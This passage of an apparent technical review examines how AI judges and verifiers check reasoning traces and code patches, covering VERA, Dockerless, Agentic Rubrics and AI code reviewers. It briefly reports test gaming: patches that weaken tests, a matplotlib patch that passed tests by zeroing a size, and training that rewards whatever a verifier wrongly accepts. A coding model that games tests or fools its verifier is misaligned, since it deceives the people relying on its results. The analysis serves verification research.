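*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes a small test of a FIRE-style agent, and the results suggest that overconfidence is a problem. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, the agent asked for a second search for 16 and settled the other 47 after the first. It got only 30 of the 63 right, so at least 17 of the 47 it settled after one search were wrong. The same model got 55 right when it was given the correct evidence.

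Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made the choice more systematic. Their judge, which picks the better of two responses, first answers set questions about each one, such as whether running code might help. The answers determine which tools it uses. On hard programming problems, a judge with one widely used prompt picked the correct solution 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. With the same prompt, accuracy on long factual answers rose only from 78% to 80%. On simple coding tasks, where the best judges were already above 97%, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. The judge had chosen the wrong tool in nine of the 30 failures the researchers inspected.

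For code, it may be safer to select claims by type, for example by looking up every claim about what a named function does. This takes more searches, but it keeps the evaluator from skipping a claim just because it sounds plausible. An evaluator can also turn claims into questions about the repository, as a system called Dockerless does, or translate them into logic.

### Errors outside any single claim

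An evaluator can extract every claim in a trace and still miss an error, because the error may be something the trace leaves out. Suppose a trace correctly describes what a function does with a full list and with an empty one, but never mentions that the function crashes when it is given no list at all. None of the trace's claims are false, but Li and colleagues' annotators would still reject it if the missing case mattered, since their rules for code summaries require the reasoning to cover all significant branches and edge cases. To notice the omission, an evaluator has to identify the possible cases from another source, such as the code or the specification.

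Unstated assumptions, like the one about which R settings the project needs, are similar. An evaluator could ask what else must be true for each step to work and add the answers to its list, but it might well share the assumption and so never list it.

A conclusion can also be wrong even when every claim behind it is true. "The function checks the user's permission" and "the function deletes the file" are both true of a function that deletes the file first and checks afterwards.

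Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this kind of error with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth story in the new order. FactScore, which checks atomic facts one by one, used GPT-4o-mini as its checker and reached an AUCROC of 0.50 at telling the accurate summaries from the shuffled ones, no better than guessing. The same model reached 0.64 when it read the whole text. An evaluator that splits a trace therefore also needs to check how the claims fit together.

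### The chance of catching an error

When the error is a false claim, an evaluator that relies on evidence has to select the claim, find evidence that settles it, and read that evidence correctly. The chance of catching the error this way is

P(selected) × P(found, given selected) × P(read correctly, given selected and found)

With made-up values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, this is 0.576, so an evaluator can be fairly good at every stage and still miss more than 40% of such errors. Perfect reading would raise the result only to 0.64, while perfect selection would raise it to 0.72.

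The formula is exact because each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. But researchers usually measure the stages in separate tests, and multiplying those results is correct only if the stages are independent. Suppose half of the false claims are about famous libraries and half are about private helpers. If the evaluator selects 95% of the library claims and 65% of the helper claims, and finds evidence at the same two rates, both averages are 0.8. The overall chance of success is then 0.60, because the same claims are easy at both stages. If the selection rates are swapped, so that helper claims are easier to select but harder to find evidence for, the overall chance is 0.56.

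Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured finding evidence and reading it separately. They gave a small 9-billion-parameter model 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets, so it didn't have to select the claims itself. When the searchable collection held only passages that annotators had picked, a single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 81%, 74% and 65% on the three datasets. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and the model had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 18 of those 33, the model had reached a definite verdict, but the system's validation rules overturned it.

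With full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Worse retrieval doesn't explain all of this, because on the Wikipedia datasets the drop came from claims whose correct label was "not enough information", which had no decisive evidence to miss. The larger collection probably gave the model more passages that looked relevant, and so made the evidence harder to interpret as well as harder to find.

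## Checking claims against documentation

Claims about a public library are often the easiest external claims to look up, because the library's developers have usually documented what each function does and a web search for the function's name usually finds the right page. VERA, Li and colleagues' evaluator, uses this by letting its judge search the web while scoring a trace. A second stage then lowers the score if the trace handles an ambiguous task badly.

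### How VERA scores a trace

The judge is GPT-4o-mini. It receives the task description, the trace and the model's output in one prompt, but no project files, tests or reference solution. The prompt describes it as a strict evaluator, warns that most AI-written reasoning contains errors, and gives it the job of finding them. The judge has to consider:

- whether the trace identifies the key technical aspects of the task;
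- whether its claims about algorithms, data structures, edge cases and syntax are correct;
- whether it leads to an output that solves the problem;
- whether it contains factual errors about the language, APIs or libraries.

(An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and classes that a library offers to other programs.)

The prompt allows web searches "when needed" to check specific technical claims. The judge then gives the whole trace a score r from 1 to 10, with a brief reason. VERA converts this to a number between 0 and 1:

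p = (r − 1) / 9

| r | What the rubric requires | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Flawless reasoning that leads to a correct solution | 1 |
| 8–9 | Minor issues that do not affect the solution | 0.78–0.89 |
| 6–7 | One moderate error or oversight | 0.56–0.67 |
| 4–5 | A significant error that would affect the solution | 0.33–0.44 |
| 2–3 | Several errors that would produce wrong results | 0.11–0.22 |
| 1 | The core approach is wrong | 0 |

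With a cut-off of 0.5, a trace needs at least a 6 to pass, so it can pass with one moderate error. The rubric also grades errors largely by their effect on the solution. In the backup example, the false belief about how `find_backups` sorts doesn't harm the code, so a judge following the rubric could find the error and still give the trace an 8.

### The `logging.shutdown` case

One CoderEval task was to write a method called `_reset_logging`, described only by the word "Reset". Python's logging module records messages about what a program is doing. The program sends each message to a logger, and handlers attached to the logger deliver it to a file, the screen or somewhere else.

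DeepSeek-R1's trace has ten steps. They import the module, then call `logging.shutdown()` to write out any messages still waiting in memory and close all handlers. Next they acquire the module's internal lock, which stops other threads from changing the loggers at the same time. They then remove the handlers from every logger, restore the default settings and release the lock. The model's code does the same things in the same order.

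CaSE scored this trace three out of three and marked all ten steps as correct, relevant and coherent. SocREval scored it four out of five. ReCEval scored it about 0.50, just below the cut-off, but only because its inference model wrongly detected a contradiction between two steps.

VERA searched the web and scored the trace at 0.333, which is a 4 on the rubric. It had found the rule in Python's *logging* documentation that programs should call `shutdown()` only as they exit and should not log anything afterwards. But a method that resets logging is presumably meant to let the program keep logging.

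The trace's claim that `shutdown()` flushes and closes all handlers is true, and the documentation describes the call in almost the same words. The mistake is the unstated assumption that a program can make this call and then carry on. An evaluator that extracted the written claim and looked for support would have found it in the first sentence of the documentation, but the warning is in the second.

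### What Python promises and what it does

In a library's documentation, developers promise certain behaviour to people who use the library in certain ways. Here, the code does more than the developers promised.

Debian's `__init__.py` is the logging module's source code as shipped with Python 3.14.0. In it, `shutdown()` goes through the handlers, newest first, and flushes and closes each one. It doesn't detach them from their loggers, and it sets no switch that would stop the module from working afterwards. What happens to the next message depends on the handler:

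- A basic stream handler, such as one that writes to the screen, carries on as before, because closing it leaves its output stream open.
- A file handler in the default mode, which adds to the end of the file, reopens the file and writes the message.
- A file handler in mode `'w'`, which starts the file afresh, drops the message without an error. Python's documentation of handlers, of which Chromium keeps a copy, mentions this exception.

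DeepSeek-R1's code removes the handlers from their loggers anyway. A program that then attached new ones would probably log normally.

The warning in the documentation came from a bug report. In *Problems using logging module with idle*, Griffini (2008) described a failure in IDLE, an editor that keeps the same Python process alive between runs. If a program logged to a file and called `shutdown()`, the closed handler stayed attached, and the next run failed with an error about writing to a closed file. Sajip (2008), the module's author, replied in the same report the next day. He didn't consider this a bug, because `shutdown()` was for programs that were about to exit, but he agreed that the documentation could be clearer and added the warning two weeks later.

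jJ (2008), in *logging shutdown*, an email thread about the change, asked whether `shutdown()` could do more to help a program start again. Sajip answered that the module can't know whether other threads still hold references to its handlers. Developers could remove the handlers themselves, he wrote, after making sure that their threads had finished. DeepSeek-R1's code does remove them, but it calls `shutdown()` first and never checks for other threads.

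So the documentation counts against the trace, while the current source code suggests that the call is mostly harmless. The documentation seems the better standard for judging reasoning. The trace is supposed to give grounds for expecting the code to work, and behaviour the developers never promised is a weak ground because they can change it at any time. But an evaluator that has read only the documentation shouldn't conclude that the code will fail.

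Documentation sometimes doesn't cover the behavior a claim describes. Smith (2019), discussing how the logging module behaves when a process copies itself, wrote that silence in the documentation means "zero guarantees", and that the only source of truth is then how existing implementations have behaved over time. An evaluator checking such a claim has to read the source code, preferably more than one version of it.

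The code in this example has a simpler fault, which Li and colleagues don't mention. It acquires and releases the lock by calling `logging._acquireLock()` and `logging._releaseLock()`. A leading underscore conventionally marks a Python function as private, and Sajip (2012) confirmed that these two were undocumented and not part of the public API. They no longer exist under those names. *Make scripts compatible with Python 3.13* describes how 3GPP, the telecommunications standards body, had to update its scripts because Python 3.13, released in October 2024, had renamed two logging functions. In the 3.14.0 source, `_prepareFork` and `_afterFork` acquire and release the lock.

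On Python 3.13 or later, DeepSeek-R1's code would therefore crash at the first of these calls, after closing every handler. *python-jsonformatter fails to build with Python 3.13* (Surma, 2024) reports the same error in another package. The matching step of the trace only mentions acquiring the module's internal lock, which is still possible because the lock still exists. Whether the code works depends on the Python version, which the task description doesn't give.

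The `shutdown()` call may not be why this trace is labeled "incorrect". Li and colleagues give that reason, but the label comes from Zhang and colleagues' annotators, who could see test results. Every CoderEval trace with that label came with failing code, so this code must have failed its tests too. Going by the 3.14.0 source, the `shutdown()` call alone would probably not cause a failure. The tests may have failed because "reset" has a particular meaning in the project, which only the project's own code or tests could show. VERA's verdict matches the label, but VERA may not have found the error the annotators had in mind.

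### How much searching helps

The table shows the AUCROC that Li and colleagues report for a plain judge, VERA without search, and VERA with search. All three use GPT-4o-mini, and each score is an average over three runs.

| Dataset | Plain judge | VERA without search | VERA with search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | 0.543 | 0.647 | 0.691 | 0.043 |
| SWEbench-RE | 0.511 | 0.481 | 0.640 | 0.159 |
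| ClassEval-RE | 0.496 | 0.631 | 0.709 | 0.078 |
| DebugBench-RE | 0.527 | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.046 |

On every dataset, VERA with search beat all six other evaluators, including SocREval and CaSE, which ran on the larger GPT-4 models. Li and colleagues report an advantage of up to 0.26, but that is over the weakest evaluator on DebugBench-RE. VERA's lead over the best competitor on that dataset, CaSE, was 0.04. On the other datasets, its lead over the best competitor ranged from 0.06 to 0.12.

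Much of VERA's lead over the plain judge does not depend on search. On CoderEval-RE, VERA led by 0.147 with search and by 0.104 without it. Search accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the lead on CoderEval-RE, ClassEval-RE and DebugBench-RE, and for all of it on SWEbench-RE.

The ambiguity stage explains only a little of the rest. Removing it while keeping search lowered the AUCROC by 0.03 on CoderEval-RE and by about 0.01 or less on the other datasets. That leaves the strict instructions and the detailed rubric as the most likely cause, though Li and colleagues didn't test them separately. A lenient judge tends to give most traces the same high score, and the ties pull its AUCROC toward 0.5, so a judge with the same knowledge can do better by spreading out its scores.

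The datasets are also small enough for chance to matter. If an evaluator's scores carry no information and have no ties, the standard error of its AUCROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

where m and n are the numbers of correct and incorrect traces. For SWEbench-RE, with 21 and 90, this is √(112 / 22,680), or about 0.07. It is still about 0.07 when the true value is near 0.64. A rough 95% interval around VERA's result on that dataset therefore runs from 0.50 to 0.78.

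The gain from search is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.10, and the gain of 0.159 would be only 1.6 times that. Both versions scored the same traces, so their errors probably partly cancel, but Li and colleagues report no test that accounts for this. For the other datasets, the formula gives standard errors of about 0.04 to 0.06, and each gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. Averaging three runs reduces the randomness in the judge's answers, but it can't make up for having few traces. Search did help on all four datasets, which is somewhat reassuring.

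VERA's scores seem to reflect the reasoning at least partly, not just the output, even though the prompt asks about both. On DebugBench-RE, the scores had an AUCROC of 0.718 when Li and colleagues compared them with the labels for the reasoning, and 0.641 when they compared them with whether the model's final answer was right. The CoderEval-RE results can't show this, because the labels there match the test results exactly.

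The rule about `logging.shutdown` has been in Python's documentation since 2008, so a current model may well get it right without a search. Search should matter more for functions that have changed since the judge was trained.

### What the judge may have found

Li and colleagues don't say how often the judge searched or which pages it read. This is especially a problem for the SWEbench-RE result, because the developers' accepted fixes for these GitHub issues are public, and a search for the text of an issue could turn up the fix. The judge could then compare the model's code with the fix, and its score might improve without it checking any claims in the trace. It couldn't do this for an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

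The paper describes no filter against such pages. Search helped most on SWEbench-RE, as we would expect if the judge had found some of the fixes. But it helped least on CoderEval-RE, whose original functions are also public, and it still added 0.078 on ClassEval-RE, where the model only had to summarize code it had been given. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain all of the gains, though they could explain a good part of the largest one. Repeating the experiment with the projects' own pages blocked would help settle this.

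Web search also helps little with questions about a particular project. In the earlier example about settings for R, the judge could have confirmed from R's documentation that `warn=-1` hides warnings, but not which settings the project needed. VERA's first stage gave that trace 6 out of 10, enough to pass, and only the ambiguity stage brought it below 0.5. A helper like `find_backups` in a private repository has no public documentation.

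### Checking every library call

A program can check every library name in the code automatically, which avoids having to choose what to look up. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria and Pârțachi, 2026) does this for API migration, where a model rewrites code to use a new API in place of an old one. Models often choose the right new function but invent something needed to call it, such as an import, a constructor or a constant. The tool parses the code into a syntax tree, collects the names in it, and looks each one up in a database built from the API's documentation. In a preliminary evaluation on Android code, it found invented names and raised far fewer false alarms than standard metrics or language-model judges.

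This kind of check would accept `logging.shutdown` in the `_reset_logging` code, because the function exists. It would flag `_acquireLock` and `_releaseLock`, which the documentation has never listed. The code runs on Python 3.12, so someone who only wanted working code might consider the flag a false alarm there, but on 3.13 the code would crash and the warning would be correct.

*Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) separates hallucination misuse, where a model uses a method or parameter that doesn't exist or that the task doesn't need, from intent misuse, where the call is valid but doesn't suit the intended operation. Looking up names can catch invented methods. Calling `shutdown()` to reset logging is closer to intent misuse, and catching it requires reading the function's description and comparing it with the task.

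*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examined model-written programs that adopted a library's changed API but still failed to run. Wrong use of parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and incorrect assumptions about what the API does caused another 16%. A tool could find many of the parameter errors by comparing each call with the documented list of parameters. The incorrect assumptions are harder to find because the names and parameters can all be correct.

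Among the programs that failed to adopt the change at all, 42.1% left the new API out and 16.4% used the old one. Checking names against the new documentation would catch an old function only if the developers had removed it, and it can't flag a call the model left out.

In the same experiments, structured API documentation improved the models' code more than anything else tested, including using larger models and reasoning prompts. These models were writing code rather than judging it, but the result suggests they can use documentation well once they have it. An evaluator could fetch the documentation entry for every library function in the code before the judge starts, instead of waiting until the judge is uncertain.

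Even the right documentation entry may not show whether a call is correct, since that can depend on values that exist only while the program runs. In plotting libraries, for example, an earlier call can restrict which arguments a later one may take. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) describes a method that gives the model both the API documentation and information about the program's variables, recorded during a run. An earlier system, LLMAPIDet, extracted rules from 600 examples of misuse and their fixes, and compared new code with the four closest rules. Using documentation removes the need to collect such examples, but recording the variables requires code that can be run.

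## Checking claims against the code repository

To check a claim about a private helper like `find_backups`, an evaluator has to read the project's own files. The patch itself, `return find_backups(project)[:3]`, only shows that the code calls something with that name. The rest of the repository can show:

- which definition the name refers to, if the project has more than one `find_backups`, and what that definition does;
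- which other code calls the function and what it expects back;
- what else depends on the function's behaviour, such as a restore command that always takes the first backup in the list.

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often code reviewers need this kind of context. They collected 1,505 comments on proposed changes in ten programming languages. Engineers confirmed each comment and recorded how much a reviewer would have to read to make it. The changed lines were enough for 754 comments (50%), while 518 (34%) needed the rest of the file and 233 (15%) needed the wider repository. Language models wrote 1,114 of the comments, so the collection probably leaves out many problems that models are bad at finding. Those may well be the problems that involve several files.

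### Finding the relevant code

A verifier can search a repository with a few ordinary shell commands. `find` lists files by name or location, `grep` and the faster `rg` list every line that contains a given piece of text, and other commands print part of a file. None of these changes anything or runs the project's code. A language model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. To find out how `find_backups` sorts, it might go through these steps:

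1. Search for `def find_backups`. Suppose this turns up two definitions, in `storage.py` and `legacy.py`.
2. Read the imports in the patched file, which show that it uses the one in `storage.py`.
3. Read that function and find the line that sorts by file name.
4. Search for `find_backups(` to see whether any callers or tests depend on the order.
5. Report the answer with the file and line numbers.

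The second command only makes sense after the first has returned two results, so a single search is often not enough. Text search can also miss calls to a function, because a Python program can build the function's name while it runs. An empty result therefore doesn't prove that nothing calls the function.

An approach that takes less compute is to pick code likely to be relevant in advance and add it to the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried this with five models, adding three pieces of code picked by either keyword search or similarity search. They report that keyword search cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 from 14.5% to 10.0%. F1 here combines the share of a model's comments that are right with the share of known problems it finds. However, their main table appears to list the keyword results beside the wrong models. In a separate breakdown, the share of problems Claude found with keyword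 search averages 43.6%, which the main table lists for GPT-5.2. With the rows realigned, neither kind of search changed any model's F1 by more than one percentage point.

They also let the models search for themselves inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models then commented much less. Claude's comments were right 39.9% of the time, up from 8.7%, but it found only 10.1% of the problems, down from 42.9%. The other four models each found less than 5%.

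*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that all eight models tested reviewed changes worse when the prompt included surrounding code and test signatures as well as the change. Those prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about models that can read whole files. Still, both studies suggest that extra code helps little unless it answers a question the reviewer has.

### How Dockerless judges a patch

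Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, built a verifier that begins by writing questions. Running a project's tests usually means building a Docker image for it, a package containing the right versions of everything the project needs. Dockerless avoids this by reading the code without running it. It receives the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch, which is the developers' own accepted fix, and works in three stages:

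1. **Questions.** From the issue and the reference patch, the model writes two to four questions. They ask where the fix belongs, how the code should behave, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break.
2. **Exploration.** A separate sub-agent takes each question, and the sub-agents work in parallel. Each one runs one read-only command at a time. Its instructions are to look for tests first, then the place where the error occurs, then definitions and callers, and finally documentation and configuration. It returns a short answer with file names and line ranges.
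3. **Verdict.** The model reads the issue, both patches and the sub-agents' answers, and outputs 1 if the candidate solves the issue or 0 if it doesn't.

To turn the verdict into a score, Dockerless uses the model's logits, the numbers that a language model computes for each possible next token before it picks one. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the logits for "1" and "0", then

score = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

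The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal and 0.88 when the logit for "1" is higher by 2. Two patches that both get a verdict of 1 can therefore have different scores.

The prompts that Zeng and colleagues print include the candidate patch only in the third stage. The questions and evidence are about the issue and the reference patch, and may not cover what the candidate relies on. If a candidate calls `find_backups` and the reference patch doesn't, no sub-agent has a particular reason to look the function up.

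All three stages use Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. To train it, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-5, do the same job on patches with known test results for 3,700 issues. They kept only the records in which GLM-5's verdict matched the tests. They also dropped explorations of fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns and allowed at most four incorrect patches for each correct one. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the remaining records.

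Zeng and colleagues write that this teaches the verifier to reason rather than to benefit from lucky matches. But the main filter checks only the verdict. With two possible verdicts, a model that misread the evidence would still often reach the right one, and its record would stay in the training data.

### How much the questions add

Zeng and colleagues tested Dockerless on 500 patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified and 276 for issues from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Half the patches in each set passed their tests, and the test results served as the correct answers, although tests are imperfect. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

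| Verifier | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| GLM-5 | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 66.7 | 62.9 |

GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 are general-purpose models that were given the same issue and two patches but could not search the repository. The DeepSWE Verifier, the best of four openly available models trained to judge patches, doesn't search it either.

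The search does not appear to account for all of Dockerless's lead. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of questions on the SWE-bench Verified patches, and Dockerless scored 78.3 with no questions, and therefore no exploration. It scored 81.0 with four questions, 79.6 with six and 80.3 with eight.

Dockerless keeps 11.6 points of its 14.3-point lead over the DeepSWE Verifier when it never looks at the repository. Those points presumably come from its training and from the reference patch. Its lead over GPT-5.4 is smaller, with 2.4 points before it asks any questions and another 2.7 from asking four. The gain from asking four questions is uncertain, because an AUC near 80 has a standard error of about two points with 250 patches of each kind, and because four was the best of the six settings tried.

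The comparison with GPT-5.4 has another weakness. Dockerless produces graded scores, while the general-purpose models had to answer 0 or 1. If Zeng and colleagues calculated AUC from those answers, the many ties probably lowered these models' results by several points. If Dockerless's scores for correct and incorrect patches followed two normal curves of equal width, reducing them to 0 or 1 would lower its AUC from 81.0 to about 73, below GPT-5.4's 75.9. On the other set, its AUC would fall from 72.1 to about 66, still ahead of every general-purpose model. Dockerless's actual scores may cluster near 0 and 1, in which case the drop would be smaller.

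Zeng and colleagues give one example in which Dockerless did much better than simpler methods. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, was drawing offset text in the wrong colour. Offset text is the small label beside an axis that shows a multiplier such as 1e6. The developers' fix added a helper variable, while the candidate patch put a condition directly in the line that sets the colour. The candidate patch passed the tests, but it scored only 0.468 on text similarity to the reference patch and 0.035 on the DeepSWE Verifier.

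Dockerless gave the patch a score of 0.996. According to Zeng and colleagues, the evidence confirmed that the fix covered both the horizontal and the vertical axis, and that it still distinguished between a label with its own colour and one that inherits its colour. Since the sub-agents never saw the candidate, they could only have established what a fix needed to do, and the final judge had to work out that this patch did it. The example shows that Dockerless can accept a fix that looks quite different from the developers' own, but Dockerless might have given the patch a high score even without the questions, so we can't conclude that they were necessary.

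### Dockerless as a training reward

Zeng and colleagues built Dockerless mainly to help train coding models. They first collected 16,000 attempts at solving issues, had Dockerless score the final patches, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate the top 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each issue eight times and is trained to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The table shows the percentage of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified and two related collections.

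| Model | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before this training | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| After imitating the 4,000 attempts | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Then rewarded by the DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Then rewarded by Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Then rewarded by real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The last two rows are close, differing by only two issues out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. But even real tests added just 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 points at this stage, so a model trained with a worse reward could not have fallen far behind. The model with real tests also had a working environment during its attempts, so the reward wasn't the only difference. The DeepSWE Verifier's row may be stronger evidence for Dockerless, since reinforcement learning with that reward brought no improvement.

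Choosing which attempts to imitate mattered more on two of the collections. A model that imitated 4,000 randomly picked attempts solved 58.2%, 44.3% and 32.0%. Imitating the attempts Dockerless chose raised those scores by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points.

Dockerless took about three minutes to score each patch twice independently, and Zeng and colleagues averaged the two scores. Scoring was only 7.2% of the total time because the average attempt took 38 minutes, but a developer waiting for a review would notice the extra three minutes.

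Working without an environment seems to hurt results more in some languages than in others. Zeng and colleagues found that training on attempts made with an environment gave better results than training on attempts made without one, by 13.3 points in C and 7.0 in Rust. They suspect the model needs the compiler's error messages in these languages, but they don't treat results from two languages as proof.

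The reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, which may be too few for the model to learn to fool its verifier. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because training also rewards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

### When there is no reference patch

Dockerless needs a reference patch, so it can only judge attempts at issues that somebody has already solved. This suits training, since public repositories contain many old issues with accepted fixes. But Dockerless can't review a fix for a new bug, which is when a developer would most want a verifier. The reference patch could also bias the questions toward the developers' approach when the issue can be solved in several ways.

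The Qwen Team tested how much a reference patch helps a somewhat different judge, one that explores a repository to decide whether a task's tests match its instructions. Adding the patch raised recall from 78.7% to 87.2% but lowered precision from 78.7% to 75.9%. So the patch helped even though the judge could already search the code.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, don't use the developers' fix. An agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores the repository once per issue and writes a rubric, a checklist of what a good patch should do. A second model, GPT-5, then marks each candidate patch against the checklist without looking at the repository. The criteria fall into four groups:

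- file change (whether the edits are small and in the right place);
- specification (whether the patch does what the issue asks);
- integrity (whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests);
- runtime (whether the code should behave properly when it runs).

Each criterion has a weight w of 1, 2 or 3 and gets a mark s of 0 or 1. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

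S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For the backup issue, an agent that had read `find_backups` might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark for `return find_backups(project)[:3]` |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at most three backups | 3 | 1 |
| Sorts by date itself, because `find_backups` sorts by file name | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves `find_backups` unchanged for its other callers | 2 | 1 |
| Edits no unrelated files | 1 | 1 |

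The patch would score 6/9, or 0.67. The second criterion has to state how the helper sorts, because the marking model can't look it up. An agent that had read only the issue would probably have written "Returns the latest backups" instead, and the marking model would probably have passed the patch based on the function's name.

Raghavendra and colleagues found the same contrast in real rubrics. For one issue, a rubric written without the repository required changes to the code that handles certain operators, while one written after exploring it specified the class to change and the method to add.

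### Choosing among sixteen patches

To test the rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues had two models attempt each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues 16 times. Each verifier then picked one patch per issue. The table shows the percentage of issues for which the chosen patch passed the tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5 reads the issue and the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
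| An agent writes tests and runs them | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| An agent writes its own fix, and GPT-5 compares | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Rubrics achieved 63% and 56% of the possible gain over random choice, compared with 50% and 41% for GPT-5 on its own. Rubrics cost a total of 29 cents per issue, while the other two methods that explore the repository cost 52 cents (generated tests) and 74 cents (a generated fix). Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, and marking each patch cost a third of a cent.

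When Claude wrote the criteria from the issue alone, without exploring the repository, the results fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% on Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points to 52.8% on Qwen3-Coder's. On Qwen3-32B's patches, this was slightly worse than GPT-5 with no rubric, so the rubric's whole advantage depended on exploration. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, the rubric still beat GPT-5 by 2.6 points, so most of its advantage came from having a checklist at all. The 1.4-point loss could be chance, because the reported uncertainty on the original 54.2% is about 2.2 points either way.

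The choice of model mattered more for writing the rubric than for marking patches against it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics written by Qwen3-32B led to about 43% of issues being solved, compared with 54% for the best models' rubrics. Replacing the marking model with the smaller GPT-5-mini lowered the result only from 54.2% to 52.6%.

Across all of Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the test results. This is higher than Dockerless's 0.81, but the patches were different and may have been easier to tell apart. Some of the 0.886 could also come from giving higher scores to all the attempts at easy issues, which doesn't help in choosing between attempts at the same issue. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes using the same kind of rubric to measure patches across tasks and models, which requires a rubric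 score of 0.8 to mean roughly the same thing on every issue.

Criteria can also be too specific. The rubric for one Django issue restricts the change to 13 particular lines of a file, so a sound fix anywhere else would lose marks. The developers' own fixes scored only 0.82 on average under Claude's rubrics, losing marks mostly for the location of the edits.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases in which a patch passed its tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of the objections as useful and 46% as redundant, too strict or otherwise mistaken. One useful objection came from a different matplotlib issue, in which saving a figure with a small inset plot could crash. The candidate patch prevented the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, which satisfied the tests. But matplotlib would then ignore the inset when cropping the figure, and the rubric required the fix to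 preserve the inset's size and position.

### Searching with the patch in view

An agent that writes a rubric before it sees any patch can't anticipate every assumption a patch will make, and neither can Dockerless's sub-agents. A reviewer that can see the patch while it explores the repository can look up whatever the patch relies on.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that in tests at OpenAI, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. They didn't test the two abilities separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from searching.

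Such reviewers still miss many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had all passed their original tests. Of these, 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The models had the whole repository and could run commands, but had no internet access or reference patch. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting. At high effort, Sonnet accepted 49% of the wrong patches and Haiku accepted 51%.

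Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require what the stricter test checks. But the reviewers also searched little. At high effort, Opus typically made four tool calls per review. At low effort, it accepted 18 patches without recorded thinking, and six of them were wrong.

Opus also seems to have remembered many of the official fixes. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't appear in that text. Shen and colleagues had other copies of Opus flag the reviews in which memory of the fix seemed decisive. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the rest. The flagged patches may have been harder to judge. But a reviewer that recognizes an issue may also compare the patch with the fix it remembers and skip the search.

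## Requiring cited evidence before a verdict

A verifier with access to the evidence won't necessarily use it. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested this on 200 patches that an agent running Gemini 3 Pro had written for issues from SWE-bench Verified. Half had passed their tests and half had failed, and the verifier had to tell which had passed without running the project's code. It always had the developers' reference patch for comparison. The table shows the percentage of patches it judged correctly.

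| How the verifier worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and the patches | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files as well | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Free exploration of the repository | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Exploration with a certificate to fill in | 91.5 | 93.0 |

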